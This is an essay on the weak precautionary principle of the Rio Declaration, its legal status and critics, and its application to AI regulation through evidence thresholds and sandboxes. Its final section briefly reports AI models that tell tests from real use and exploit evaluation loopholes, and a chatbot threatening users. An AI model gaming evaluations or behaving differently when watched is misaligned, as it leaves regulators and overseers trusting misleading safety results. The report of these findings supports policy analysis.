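# The weak precautionary principle of the 1992 Rio Declaration and its application to AI

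## What Principle 15 says and what legal force it has

Principle 15 is a two-sentence clause in the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, a set of 27 principles that governments adopted at the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992. It is the standard example of a precautionary principle, a rule about how to act on a threat that science has not fully established. Under Principle 15, a government that faces a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective protection. It is a weak precautionary principle because it rules out one reason for delay but does not oblige anyone to stop a risky activity or prove it safe, which a strong precautionary principle usually does. The negotiators had ozone loss and global warming in mind. Supporters and opponents of AI regulation now argue about precaution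 too, and how much either side can draw from Principle 15 depends on its wording and legal force.

### The parts of the clause

The first sentence of Principle 15 is general: states "shall" apply the precautionary approach widely, "according to their capabilities", to protect the environment. The second contains the rule that where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", "lack of full scientific certainty shall ..." to put off cost-effective measures against environmental degradation.

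Principle 15 applies where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage". Because of the word "or", serious damage counts even if people could eventually undo it, and irreversible damage counts without any separate showing that it is serious. Taken literally, this would cover trivial changes, since almost any building project changes something permanently, so a sensible reader adds some minimum of importance. The drafters did not specify how probable a threat must be.

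Principle 15 is just as loose about the state of knowledge. It applies where "full scientific certainty" is lacking. Such certainty is rare, so this condition holds for nearly every environmental question, from one that rests on a single worrying study to one where only details remain open. The wording rules out a demand for conclusive proof, but it sets no minimum level of evidence below which a government may ignore a worry, and judges later had to supply one.

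The rule bars only one reason for waiting, which is scientific uncertainty. A government may still wait because the proposed measure would not work, or because a different measure would do more good. The rule also does not make uncertainty a reason to act. The case for acting has to rest on the threat and on what the measure would achieve and cost. Cost matters because the rule covers only "cost-effective" measures, a term the Declaration does not define. Readers take it to mean either the lowest-cost way to reach a given level of protection or, more broadly, a measure whose benefits exceed its costs.

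*Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), an advisory opinion on seabed mining from the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS), identifies two limits on Principle 15. According to the opinion, the principle's first sentence seems to cover precaution in general, but the second narrows it to serious or irreversible damage, to cost-effective measures and to environmental degradation. The opinion also notes that states apply the principle according to their capabilities, so a rich state may have to do more than a poor one.

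Suppose a factory discharges a solvent into a lake. Two studies link the solvent to failed breeding in a trout found nowhere else, and a third finds no effect. An inexpensive filter at the outlet would catch most of the solvent. Under Principle 15, the environment minister may not postpone a decision about the filter because the studies disagree. The minister could still reject the filter if it turned out not to catch this solvent, or if lining the factory's storage ponds would protect the trout equally well for less money. Principle 15 does not require the minister to close the factory or the owner to show that the solvent is harmless.

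### Where the wording came from

The precautionary principle grew out of West German environmental policy of the 1970s. The *Vorsorgeprinzip*, or foresight principle, entered the country's clean-air law in 1974, and officials later used it to justify strict measures against acid rain and North Sea pollution. The German version already required, among other conditions, a threat of serious or irreversible harm and some proportion between the measure and the hazard. The principle reached international politics through efforts to protect the North Sea. In London in November 1987, ministers from the surrounding states declared that the most dangerous substances might need controls "even before a causal link has been established by absolutely clear scientific evidence".

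The wording that became Principle 15 developed during 1990. In May, ministers at Bergen in Norway agreed that lack of full scientific certainty should not be a reason for postponing measures against environmental degradation, and they did not mention cost. In July, the leaders of seven large industrial economies, meeting in Houston, applied the same idea only to actions "justified in their own right". In November, ministers at the Second World Climate Conference added "cost-effective" to the wording.

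The qualifier "cost-effective" already appears in the United Nations' *Rio de Janeiro Charter/Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), a draft that China and Pakistan tabled on 19 March for the developing countries (the Group of 77). The draft's precautionary sentence follows the November 1990 version almost word for word, so the phrase was not a concession that poor countries made to rich ones in the last weeks of bargaining. Rich countries may still have proposed it originally. Chee's *The Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (2012), an account by an observer at the Group of 77's meetings, reports that the group's text included selected proposals from northern countries. The reference to capabilities looks more like the developing countries' own contribution, since it appears in the March draft but not in the 1990 declarations.

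The word "approach" came later still. The March draft said that "precautionary measures" "must anticipate, prevent, attack or minimize the causes of" environmental damage. Within about two weeks, before the preparatory talks in New York closed on 3 April, negotiators replaced this with a milder instruction to apply "the precautionary approach" widely. In the discussion of Principle 15, Chee mentions that some states were reluctant to accept precaution at all, and that the Nordic countries and the United States tried and failed to add preventive measures, but mentions no dispute over the word "approach". The word may have been chosen because some people at the time, notably in Britain, took a precautionary "principle" to mean setting scientific analysis aside, whereas an "approach" was explicitly grounded in science.

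The same negotiators changed "should not be used as a reason" to "shall not". The final text is therefore stricter than the draft about using scientific uncertainty as an excuse for delay, but softer about the action it calls for. The wording did not change after that. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which covered the talks, the Declaration was the only text to go to Rio without disputed passages in brackets, and only the United States wanted to reopen it.

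### From declaration to law

The Declaration is not a treaty, and a state does not break international law merely by departing from it. Sands and Galizzi (2012) call it non-binding but add that some of its provisions reflect customary law and others reflect emerging rules. Customary rules bind states even without a treaty, because states generally follow them and regard them as law. The main legal dispute about Principle 15 has been whether precaution is part of customary law.

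Treaties can give the principle legal force more directly. Article 3(3) of the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, which opened for signature at the same summit, contains nearly the same sentence, but the binding treaty has "should not" where the non-binding Declaration has "shall not". The Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement adopt the convention's principles by reference. The Cartagena Protocol, a treaty on genetically modified organisms under the Convention on Biological Diversity, cites Principle 15 in its statement of objectives.

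For states outside such a treaty, or for threats that no treaty covers, whether precaution is binding depends on customary international law, and the first tribunals to consider this were wary. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel ruled on a complaint by the United States, Canada and Argentina that the European Communities had stalled the approval of genetically modified crops. The Europeans argued that precaution had become a general principle of international law. The panel noted that lawyers were still debating the point and that no international court had settled it. It declined to take a side, and found that the Europeans had broken trade rules by delaying unduly.

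Four years later, in the *Pulp Mills* case, Argentina challenged Uruguay before the International Court of Justice for authorising a mill on a river the two countries share. Argentina argued that precaution placed the burden of proof on Uruguay, which would have had to show that the mill would cause no significant damage. The Court accepted that a precautionary approach might be relevant in interpreting the two countries' river treaty, but held that it did not therefore reverse the burden of proof. Argentina still had to supply the evidence for its own claims.

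The seabed opinion came less than a year later and went much further. It addressed what a state owes when it sponsors a company to explore for minerals under the high seas. The mining regulations told sponsoring states to apply Principle 15, and the ITLOS judges held that this turned a non-binding statement into a binding obligation. They added that precaution is also "an integral part" of a state's general obligation of due diligence, which applies even outside the regulations. Due diligence requires a state to take all appropriate measures to prevent damage, but not to guarantee that no damage will occur. The judges said that this duty applies where the evidence about an activity's effects is insufficient "but where there are plausible indications of potential risks", and that a state fails in its duty if it disregards those risks.

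That phrase sets a minimum level of evidence, which Principle 15 does not. Proof of harm is unnecessary, but a suspicion with nothing plausible behind it is not enough. The judges found support in a 1999 order about southern bluefin tuna, in which the tribunal could not conclusively assess the parties' scientific evidence but still found that measures were urgent. They were more careful about custom, describing "a trend towards making this approach part of customary international law", which implies that the approach was not yet clearly part of customary law. To support the trend, they quoted the Court's remark in *Pulp Mills* that precaution may be relevant, but left out what it had said about the burden of proof.

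In May 2024 the full tribunal applied this reasoning in its advisory opinion on climate change. The law of the sea convention does not mention precaution, but the judges found it implicit in the convention's definition of marine pollution, which covers substances likely to cause harm as well as those that already have.

### What the 2025 climate opinion changed

In 2010 the International Court of Justice said only that precaution might help in interpreting one river treaty. In its advisory opinion on climate change of 23 July 2025, requested by the UN General Assembly, the Court quoted Principle 15 and placed precaution among the guiding principles for interpreting and applying the most directly relevant rules of law. It chose these principles selectively, leaving out the neighbouring Principle 16, under which the polluter should pay. The Court wrote "precautionary approach or principle"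 throughout, so it gave no weight to the Rio Declaration's choice of the word "approach".

The Court's more important step was to connect precaution to the customary duty to prevent significant harm to the environment, which binds states whether or not they have joined a climate treaty. It adopted the seabed judges' conclusion about plausible indications of risk and held that precaution, "where applicable", guides states in working out what this duty requires. Foster, in *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States*, calls the Court "unequivocal" that precaution applies under scientific uncertainty. The text supports this, since the Court wrote that states should not "refrain from or delay" preventive action because the science is unsettled.

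A state must do more as the evidence of a risk gets stronger. It may not ignore plausible indications of a risk. When there is reliable evidence of a risk of significant harm, it must take appropriate measures, and when recognised science shows that significant harm is highly probable, the standard becomes more demanding for every state. States must also seek the information they need to judge a risk, within their means, so a government cannot reduce its duty by staying ignorant.

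The trade panel left the legal status of precaution open in 2006, and the 2025 opinion changed that by giving precaution a settled place inside a duty that is itself customary law. But the Court did not declare precaution a customary rule in its own right, and it said that the guiding principles within the climate treaties "do not constitute standalone obligations". It also left the 2010 ruling on the burden of proof unchanged, citing the same paragraph of *Pulp Mills* only for the "possible relevance" of precaution. Advisory opinions do not bind states as judgments bind the parties to a case, although governments and other courts give them great weight.

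That duty concerns the environment, and the rulings give little support for applying Principle 15 to other fields. Some of those fields have their own precautionary rules: world trade law, for instance, lets states adopt provisional food-safety measures when the evidence is insufficient, and European Union law applies precaution to human health. But these rules rest on particular treaties and bind only the parties to them. The general duty would cover an AI data centre that threatened a river, as it would any other industrial plant. It would cover an AI system that threatened an election or a power grid only if the damage reached the environment. Otherwise, a lawyer would have to argue by analogy to apply Principle 15.

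### Permission or duty

Lawyers read the principle in two ways. The first is as a permission to restrict an activity on incomplete evidence, which a government can cite if others object that it should have waited for proof. The European side in the crops dispute used precaution this way, to defend measures it had already taken. This reading fits the wording in that Principle 15 does not name any measure that a state must take. But it does not fully explain the words "shall not", which are addressed to governments that delay rather than to those that act.

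On the second reading, the principle imposes a duty, and a government that does nothing about a plausible threat breaks the law. The seabed opinion and the 2025 climate opinion both support this for environmental harm. The Court added that whether a risk of significant harm exists is an objective question, so a state cannot avoid the duty by declaring itself unconvinced. This duty of diligence requires a state to investigate, assess the risk and adopt measures suited to the evidence and to its own means, but leaves it a good deal of choice among those measures. A campaigner can therefore cite the principle to argue that a government must respond to a plausible threat of serious pollution, but needs other support to argue that the response must be a ban.

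## How it differs from strong versions, and whether it says enough

Critics say that strong precautionary principles are impossible to follow and that weak ones, such as Principle 15, require only what everyone already does.

### Three stronger texts

The *World Charter for Nature*, a UN General Assembly resolution, passed in 1982, a decade before Rio, by 111 votes to 1 with 18 abstentions. It calls for an exhaustive examination before any activity likely to pose a "significant risk" to nature, and for the activity's proponents to demonstrate that the expected benefits outweigh the potential damage. It adds that where potential adverse effects "are not fully understood, the activities should not proceed". This last clause fits badly with the demand to weigh benefits against potential damage, because people do that weighing when they are unsure about the damage, and the clause stops the activity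 whenever they are unsure. Scientists almost never understand an ecosystem fully, so anyone applying the clause literally would rarely get as far as weighing the benefits.

Thirty-two scientists, lawyers, activists and others met in January 1998 at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. Their statement, which appears in the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity raises threats of harm to health or the environment, even if science has not fully established cause and effect. The harm need not be serious. The proponent bears the burden of proof, but the statement doesn't specify what the proponent has to prove. It could be something routine, such as that a factory meets an emission limit, or something impossible, such as that the factory will never hurt anyone. The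 organisers' introduction leans towards the second, since it requires those responsible for an activity to "vouch for its harmlessness".

In *Cloning*, testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, Blackwelder (2002), president of the environmental group Friends of the Earth, described a stronger principle. Under it, when an activity risks significant damage and science is uncertain about the nature or likelihood of that damage, decisions should prevent the activity "unless and until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur".

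| | Principle 15 | World Charter | Wingspread | Blackwelder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Threat of serious or irreversible damage | Likely significant risk to nature | Any threat of harm to health or the environment | Uncertain risk of significant damage to health or the environment |
| Burden of proof | Not assigned | On the proponent | On the proponent | In effect, on the proponent |
| Standard of proof | Less than full certainty; no minimum | Benefits outweigh potential damage | Not stated | Damage will not occur |
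| Place of costs | Measures must be cost-effective | The activity's benefits count | Not mentioned, though alternatives need examining | None |
| When evidence is missing | No excuse for delaying protection | Activity should not proceed | Precautionary measures of some kind | Activity may not proceed |

The three stronger texts cannot be ranked on a single scale. The Wingspread statement has the lowest trigger, but a warning label might satisfy it. Blackwelder's trigger is higher, but it leads to a ban that hardly anyone could lift.

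### The paralysis objection

The best-known attack on strong precaution is *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), by the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein. He took the strong principle to require regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost high. The risk need only pass a minimal test of scientific plausibility. But regulation creates possible risks too. Slow drug approval protects patients from badly tested medicines, while it keeps useful medicines from others. A ban on nuclear power may push a country towards coal. If the principle forbids creating such risks, it forbids building reactors, banning them, and every policy in between.

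Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, illustrates this with a dispute over arsenic in American drinking water. In the worst case, more than 100 people a year might die under the existing limit of 50 parts per billion. A limit of 10 parts per billion would cost over $200 million a year and might save as few as six lives. Expensive rules can also cause deaths by making people poorer, and low-end estimates put this at one death for every $7 million spent. At that rate, the stricter limit might cause nearly 30 deaths a year. Sunstein does not vouch for the estimate, and others go as high as $50 million per death, which would mean four deaths a year. But if the mere possibility of harm is enough to trigger the principle, regulators could not ignore the estimate.

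According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, the economist Alan Randall replies that Sunstein assumes any risk is enough to trigger the principle and that the risks of acting and not acting are about equal. The arsenic figures are evidence against the second assumption. A regulator who compared the two worst cases, more than 100 deaths against nearly 30, would tighten the limit rather than be paralysed. Sunstein anticipated this reply and answered that anyone who weighs the risks on both sides has substantially rebuilt the principle. His answer is fair for the definition he attacked, which contains no instruction to compare risks.

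Defenders could also read the texts literally. The Wingspread statement and Blackwelder's formula apply to "activities", and a government ban is arguably not one, so the ban would need no justification. This reading removes the contradiction but ignores the harm a ban can do. Blackwelder wanted at least a moratorium on cloning human embryos for research. According to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 107-541*, the biologist Rudolf Jaenisch told the same senators that closing off this research would deny suffering patients a possible cure. Anyone who counts only the harm from new activities needs a reason for leaving those patients out. Sunstein suspects that there is no good reason, and that people overlook such harm because they feel losses more keenly than missed gains and tend to think of nature as benign.

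Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, replied that Sunstein had attacked a caricature, much closer to Blackwelder's formula than to the Wingspread statement. In the version Sachs defends, regulation is the default for serious threats, and the promoter can lift it by meeting a standard that legislators have set. That standard might be the absence of substantial risk to health, compliance with a safety code, or even a showing that benefits exceed costs, in which case the promoter has to do the analysis.

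American law already contains many rules of this kind. A manufacturer must show the Food and Drug Administration that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it. All fifty states require doctors to have a licence. Legislators chose this rule despite risks on both sides, since licensing limits the supply of doctors, and about 65 million Americans lived in areas short of health professionals when Sachs wrote. A rule can also allow for the opposing risk. The Stockholm Convention, a treaty on long-lasting pollutants, bans the insecticide DDT but exempts countries that register to use it against mosquitoes that carry malaria.

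Sachs's most telling example is the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, which instead put the burden of proof on the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The agency had to prove that a chemical posed an "unreasonable risk" before restricting it. In the law's first thirty-five years, it did this for five of the tens of thousands of chemicals on the market.

These cases show that a strong principle can work, but they are weaker evidence that the principle itself guided the decisions. The states that license doctors judged unqualified surgeons to be a worse danger than a shortage of qualified ones, and the negotiators who exempted DDT traded one risk against another, which is roughly what Sunstein recommends. The principle settles who must produce the evidence and what happens in the meantime, and the record on chemicals suggests that this matters a great deal. Sachs also points out that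 the American drug industry has flourished under strict approval rules, but the industry's success doesn't measure how many patients died waiting for approvals.

Sachs accepts that the strong principle has limits. An epidemic has no promoter who could bear the burden of proof, and official gatekeeping is expensive, so Sachs would reserve the principle for serious threats that milder tools such as liability cannot handle. The paralysis objection still succeeds against Blackwelder's wording, because nobody has ever proved that a medicine will harm no one.

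### Whether the weak version decides anything

Principle 15 avoids these problems because it forbids only a bad argument for delay. Its critics think that is too little. Sunstein calls weak versions "a truism". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Catriona McKinnon objects that anyone could comply with a weak principle without ever taking a precaution. Another philosopher, Martin Peterson, argues that a principle has no real content unless it gives a precise instruction for every state of the evidence.

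The charge that nobody disputes the weak version is the easiest to answer. Sunstein cites a 1998 poll in which nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that nobody should take economically costly steps against global warming until "we are sure" it is a problem. He accepts that countering such demands for certainty is useful. Governments have made the same demand. Sachs points to a 2001 European Environment Agency study, *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, which documents governments failing to regulate asbestos, tobacco and other hazards until long after the risks were widely known.

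McKinnon and Peterson need a different answer, which is that Principle 15 governs arguments rather than actions. It can change a decision without prescribing one, as a rule of evidence can change a verdict. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Daniel Steel goes further. He argues that a ban on using uncertainty as a reason for inaction also rules out any method that cannot reach a decision without numerical probabilities, as cost-benefit analysis often cannot. The text of Principle 15 does not support so broad a reading. It applies only to cost-effective measures, so it cannot have been meant to exclude every comparison of costs.

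The rule's practical effect depends on which other reasons for delay are available. At the solvent factory, the minister can't use disagreement among the studies as a reason to wait, but can still reject a filter that fails to catch the solvent.

The hard case is an owner who argues that nobody can show the filter is worth its price, because nobody knows whether the solvent harms the trout. This turns the same uncertainty into an objection about cost. If "cost-effective" means that benefits must exceed costs, the objection has some merit and the rule achieves little. If it means the cheapest way to reach a given level of protection, the objection fails, because the minister first decides how well to protect the trout and then looks for the cheapest method. The owner can still argue for less protection, but has to do so openly.

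In 1991 a US federal appeals court struck down the EPA's ban on most uses of asbestos, partly because, as Sachs notes, the agency had not fully analysed the costs and benefits of measures short of a ban. Principle 15 would probably not have saved the ban, because the missing analysis concerned alternative remedies rather than the science of harm.

### Gardiner's conditions for choosing by the worst case

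A government that has stopped using uncertainty as an excuse still has to choose something, often without reliable probabilities. In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a rule for some of these choices, based on a method called maximin: compare the worst outcome of each option, and take the option whose worst outcome is best. Maximin requires no probabilities, only a ranking of outcomes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a small table to show why it makes a poor general rule (higher numbers are better):

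| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative 1 | 7 | 6 |
| Alternative 2 | 15 | 5 |

Maximin selects Alternative 1 because its worst case is 6, while Alternative 2's is 5. This choice gives up 8 points in Scenario 1 to gain one point in Scenario 2. If Scenario 1 has a 99 per cent chance, Alternative 1 yields 6.99 on average and Alternative 2 yields 14.9. Alternative 2 has the better average whenever the chance of Scenario 1 is above one in nine.

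Gardiner therefore allows maximin only under four conditions, adapted from the political philosopher John Rawls:

- Nobody can know how likely the outcomes are, or any estimate is extremely insecure.
- The decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
- The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

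The table does not meet these conditions. Someone who knows the 99 per cent figure knows the likelihoods, most people would much rather have 15 than 7, and it is hard to call 5 unacceptable if 6 is fine. But suppose the numbers are days of drinking water for a stranded crew, rescue will take six days, and nobody can say which scenario is likelier. Alternative 1 now guarantees survival, water left over after the rescue is worth almost nothing, and everyone might die under Alternative 2. Maximin is plainly right in this case. The demand for realism matters because otherwise an opponent could defeat any option by inventing a disaster for it.

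The conditions also exclude cases where every option might end badly. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in which a lake is dying and scientists disagree about why. Adding iron acetate might save the lake, might be unnecessary or might fail, but in every case it would do some harm to animals that drink there. The worst result of treatment is a dead lake and sick animals, which Hansson scores at −17. The worst result of doing nothing is a dead lake, at −12, so plain maximin recommends doing nothing. But if a dead lake is itself unacceptable, neither option guarantees an acceptable minimum, so the rule does not apply under Gardiner's conditions.

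Greg Bognar, another philosopher, objects that Gardiner's rule is redundant because, in the cases it covers, a decision-maker could reach the same answer by treating the unknown scenarios as equally likely and choosing the option with the best average outcome. The usual reply is that assigning equal odds is a guess, even if it looks like knowledge. A more practical worry is that the rule's conditions seldom all hold at once. For example, patients waiting for a new medicine care a great deal about gains above the minimum, so the rule would not justify holding the medicine back. Gardiner accepts that people will disagree about whether the conditions hold, and thinks the argument over climate policy is largely a disagreement of this kind, for instance about which outcomes are unacceptable.

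### Sunstein's two narrower principles

After attacking the strong version, Sunstein proposed two precautionary principles of his own in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), one for irreversible harm and one for catastrophic harm. Together they roughly match the trigger of Principle 15, although "catastrophic" is a much higher bar than the declaration's "serious".

The irreversible-harm principle rests on what economists call option value. When a loss would be permanent and knowledge is improving, it is worth paying something to keep the choice open. Suppose draining a marsh would earn $10 million, and the marsh is equally likely to be worth nothing or $16 million, depending on whether it filters a city's water. Draining it now yields $2 million on average, the $10 million less an expected loss of $8 million. If a year's study would settle the question, waiting yields $5 million on average,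 because the owner would drain the marsh only if it proved worthless. A delay is therefore worth up to $3 million. Under this principle, uncertainty is a reason for caution, which it never is under Principle 15, but only if the owner is likely to learn something from the study. Precautions can be irreversible too, since money spent on a treatment plant cannot be recovered.

Under the catastrophic-harm principle, regulators give special attention to the worst outcomes even when they cannot assign them reliable probabilities. One reason is that a tiny chance of an enormous loss can outweigh a likely small one when probability is multiplied by size. Another is that people will pay extra to avoid a large loss, as they do when they buy insurance. Sunstein observes that most people would rather lose $20 for certain than run a one per cent risk of losing $1,980, although the average loss from the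 risk is slightly lower, at $19.80.

In an earlier version, Sunstein limited the principle to cases where reducing the danger does not cost a huge amount or draw resources away from more pressing problems. Sachs objects that the principle would then rarely apply, because preventing a catastrophe nearly always costs a great deal, as with global warming, Sunstein's own main example. The objection is strong if "huge" refers to a sum of money. If it means huge in relation to the harm, the principle could justify very large spending, but regulators would need some idea of how likely the catastrophe is, and the principle was supposed to work without that information.

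## When uncertain evidence about AI is enough to act

Principle 15 sets no minimum level of evidence, and the judges' phrase "plausible indications" is hard to apply to an AI system that passes some safety tests and fails others. In *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (2025), the economist Kaivanto proposed an answer for AI based on signal detection theory, a statistical method for deciding whether a noisy reading is a real signal. On this account, the evidence a government needs depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do, so weak evidence is enough if a false alarm would do little harm and a missed danger would be disastrous.

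### How the threshold works

The calculation starts with one measure, because how much harm a mistake does depends on what the government would do. Suppose the measure is a year's delay in releasing an AI model, and a test scores how much the model helps novices with dangerous biology. Harmless models score 0 on average and harmful ones score d. Scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so the test distinguishes the groups better when d is larger.

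R is society's loss from a false alarm (delaying a harmless model rather than releasing it) divided by its loss from a missed harm (releasing a harmful model rather than delaying it). R = 1/1000 therefore means that a missed harm is a thousand times worse than a false alarm. If the delay creates dangers of its own, R rises and the case for restriction weakens. Kaivanto's method thus includes the comparison of risks that Sunstein found missing from strong precautionary principles.

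A score of x is e^(dx − d²/2) times as likely to come from a harmful model as from a harmless one. The government should restrict when this ratio is greater than R multiplied by the odds, before the test, that the model is harmless. Taking logarithms and solving for x gives the threshold score:

x* = [ln R + ln(P(harmless)/P(harmful))]/d + d/2

The government restricts the model if it scores above x*. With d = 0.5 the test is weak, since a harmful model outscores a harmless one only 64 per cent of the time. The threshold then depends on the other two inputs as follows:

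| Probability of harm before the test | R | x* | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 1/1000 | −9.2 | Restrict, whatever the test shows |
| 10 per cent | 1/10 | 0.04 | The test decides |
| 10 per cent | 1000 | 18.5 | Allow, whatever the test shows |
| One in a million | 1/1000 | 14.1 | Allow, whatever the test shows |
| One in a million | One in a billion | −13.6 | Restrict, whatever the test shows |

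Nearly all scores fall between −3 and 3.5, so in four of the five rows no realistic result would change the decision. In the second row the decision depends on the result, but the test distinguishes harmful models from harmless ones poorly. The government would restrict about 68 per cent of harmful models and 48 per cent of harmless ones.

The first and fourth rows differ only in the probability of harm, but the first leads to restriction and the fourth to permission. In the fifth row the probability is still one in a million, but the missed harm is a million times worse than in the fourth, so the answer is again to restrict. The test result has much less influence. A harmless model would score 3 or more only about once in 740 attempts, yet a score of 3 raises the odds of harm only about fourfold. People who disagree about AI often differ by factors of thousands in their estimates of the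 risk, so with a test this weak, their initial estimates determine whether they would restrict the model, whatever it scores.

A large enough loss can justify restriction however small its probability. An infinite loss would make R zero, so any suspicion would justify restriction. Kaivanto excludes infinite losses for this reason, but a finite loss as large as human extinction can have nearly the same effect.

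Kaivanto equates Principle 15 with the cases where the government should restrict without waiting for a better test. The smaller the chance of a contrary result the government will tolerate, the more extreme the threshold must be. Kaivanto's illustrations imply a tolerance of about 0.3 per cent. At that tolerance, with a test of d = 0.5 and a 10 per cent probability of harm, the government would restrict the model at once if a missed harm were more than about 41 times as bad as a false alarm, and allow it at once if a missed harm were less than about twice as bad.

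### Whether anyone can estimate the probability

The formula needs a probability of harm, and for the worst AI risks there may be no sound way to get one. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that it is "not meaningful" to estimate the risk from artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most tasks). They reason that forecasters have no past data against which to calibrate their predictions. Anyone can check a weather forecaster's "10 per cent chance of rain" by counting how often it rains after such forecasts, but nobody can check a forecast of human extinction this way.

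Surveys of experts do not solve this problem. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) cites a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers believed that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. That is a good reason to take the possibility seriously, but it does not show that the researchers could tell a 10 per cent risk from a 0.1 per cent one. In the worked example, that difference could determine whether to act.

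Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that policymakers should stay noncommittal and not act on speculative estimates. Their premise is strong, but their conclusion is harder to accept because leaving a system alone also relies on an uncertain judgement about risk. Suppose the available test provides no useful information and a missed harm would be a thousand times worse than a false alarm. A government that wants to minimise expected loss should then allow the system only if it puts the probability of harm below about one in a thousand, and it has no past data for estimating that probability either. It could use a rule that needs no probabilities, such as Gardiner's, but only where his conditions hold.

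Their objection is also weaker for narrower dangers. Developers can test whether a model gives useful help with a biological weapon, even if they cannot say how often someone would use that help.

Kaivanto accepts that opposing interest groups will contest the probabilities and costs, and expects the dispute to get worse as trust in science declines. For people who believe that risk research is uninformative, d is zero, and the decision rests entirely on their own view of the odds and the stakes. One group then wants to shut down AI development and another wants to remove every restriction, and no test result could make them agree.

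### Waiting and regulatory sandboxes

Where the costs are less unequal, Kaivanto recommends waiting and monitoring. A better test may become available, and a government that wrongly permits a harmful activity loses the chance to use it when deciding. Kaivanto adds this loss to the cost of a missed harm, much as Sunstein, in his irreversible-harm principle, values keeping a choice open.

The formula does not include waiting as an option, since any score falls above or below the threshold. The advice to wait also assumes that d will improve soon enough to justify the delay. This advice is hard to reconcile with Principle 15. A government that leaves a possibly dangerous system on general sale because the science is unsettled is using the excuse that the principle rules out, unless restricting the system would not be cost-effective.

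Kaivanto's preferred way to wait is a regulatory sandbox, in which a company tests a product on a small scale, usually for about six months, while a regulator watches and may relax some rules. Britain's financial regulator popularised the term in 2016, and 142 sandboxes were open worldwide by 2024. In May 2024 the British medicines regulator opened AI Airlock, a sandbox for AI medical devices. Few people use the product during the trial, so even a harmful one can do only limited damage, which keeps R in the range where the decision can still depend on evidence. Meanwhile the regulator learns what the product does and how serious each kind of mistake would be.

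Sandboxes work for a tool that reads chest X-rays, because the regulator can list who will use it and what could go wrong. They work much less well for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The uses of these models are open-ended and include careless and malicious ones that the developer never intended. People can also run some of these models on their own computers in any country. Kaivanto concludes that extending sandboxes to general-purpose models would be "over-reach", and that any attempt would need a different theory.

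The same difficulty affects the formula, because nobody can calculate R without describing the possible harms. A rough estimate is sometimes enough. In the first row of the table, R could be ten times larger and the threshold would still be about −4.6, low enough to justify restriction regardless of the test result. But for general-purpose models, estimates of R often differ by much more than a factor of ten, so the formula is more useful for showing where people disagree than for settling who is right.

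### The evidence dilemma

AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects accumulates slowly. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by over 100 experts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

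Time alone may not resolve the dilemma. According to Bengio and colleagues, it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. A harmful model that behaves well only during tests will score closer to a harmless one, which reduces d in Kaivanto's terms. A regulator who hasn't noticed this change will put too much trust in a good result.

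Casper and colleagues argue that demands for evidence can delay action. They compare recent calls for "evidence-based" AI policy with older campaigns against regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and in 1990 the physicist Fred Singer called climate science too uncertain to justify drastic action. The comparison is a good reason to ask who benefits from a demand for proof, but it doesn't show that the AI risks are real. Large studies had already linked smoking to lung cancer by 1965, and no comparable evidence exists for the most extreme AI risks.

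Their other argument is stronger and does not depend on anyone's motives. Much of the relevant evidence belongs to companies that have little reason to publish it. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening some users, and Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing a report on the causes. A government that waits for evidence only the companies hold may wait indefinitely.

Casper and colleagues therefore distinguish substantive regulation from process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, for example by banning some use of AI. Process regulation governs how developers go about it, for example by requiring them to register large models, assess their risks and report serious incidents. They argue that limited understanding can be a fair reason to postpone a ban, but that it is a reason to introduce reporting duties sooner, because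 the reports would supply the missing information. This goes further than Principle 15, under which uncertainty is never in itself a reason to act. It is closer to the duty to seek information that the International Court of Justice described in 2025 for environmental harm.

They call the downside of registration "practically negligible" because some companies would do unnecessary paperwork, which is trivial beside the many large-scale risks from AI. That comparison is too generous to registration. In Kaivanto's terms, the burden of a false alarm should be compared with the harm that the measure would prevent, and a register prevents very little by itself. It is mainly valuable because it could lead to better tests and decisions later, so the case for it depends on whether officials would read the reports and act on them.

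A chartered engineer who opposes early regulation, writing as prof serious (2026), reaches a similar conclusion. *Regulating What We Do Not Understand* warns that rules against speculative harms can prolong uncertainty by blocking the experiments that would show whether the harms are real. That is a serious objection to bans, but it has little force against reporting duties. The engineer proposes an observatory with access to company data, reports of accidents and near misses, and a direct route to bodies that can step in quickly. The observatory probably could not get that data reliably unless companies had some legal duty to provide it.

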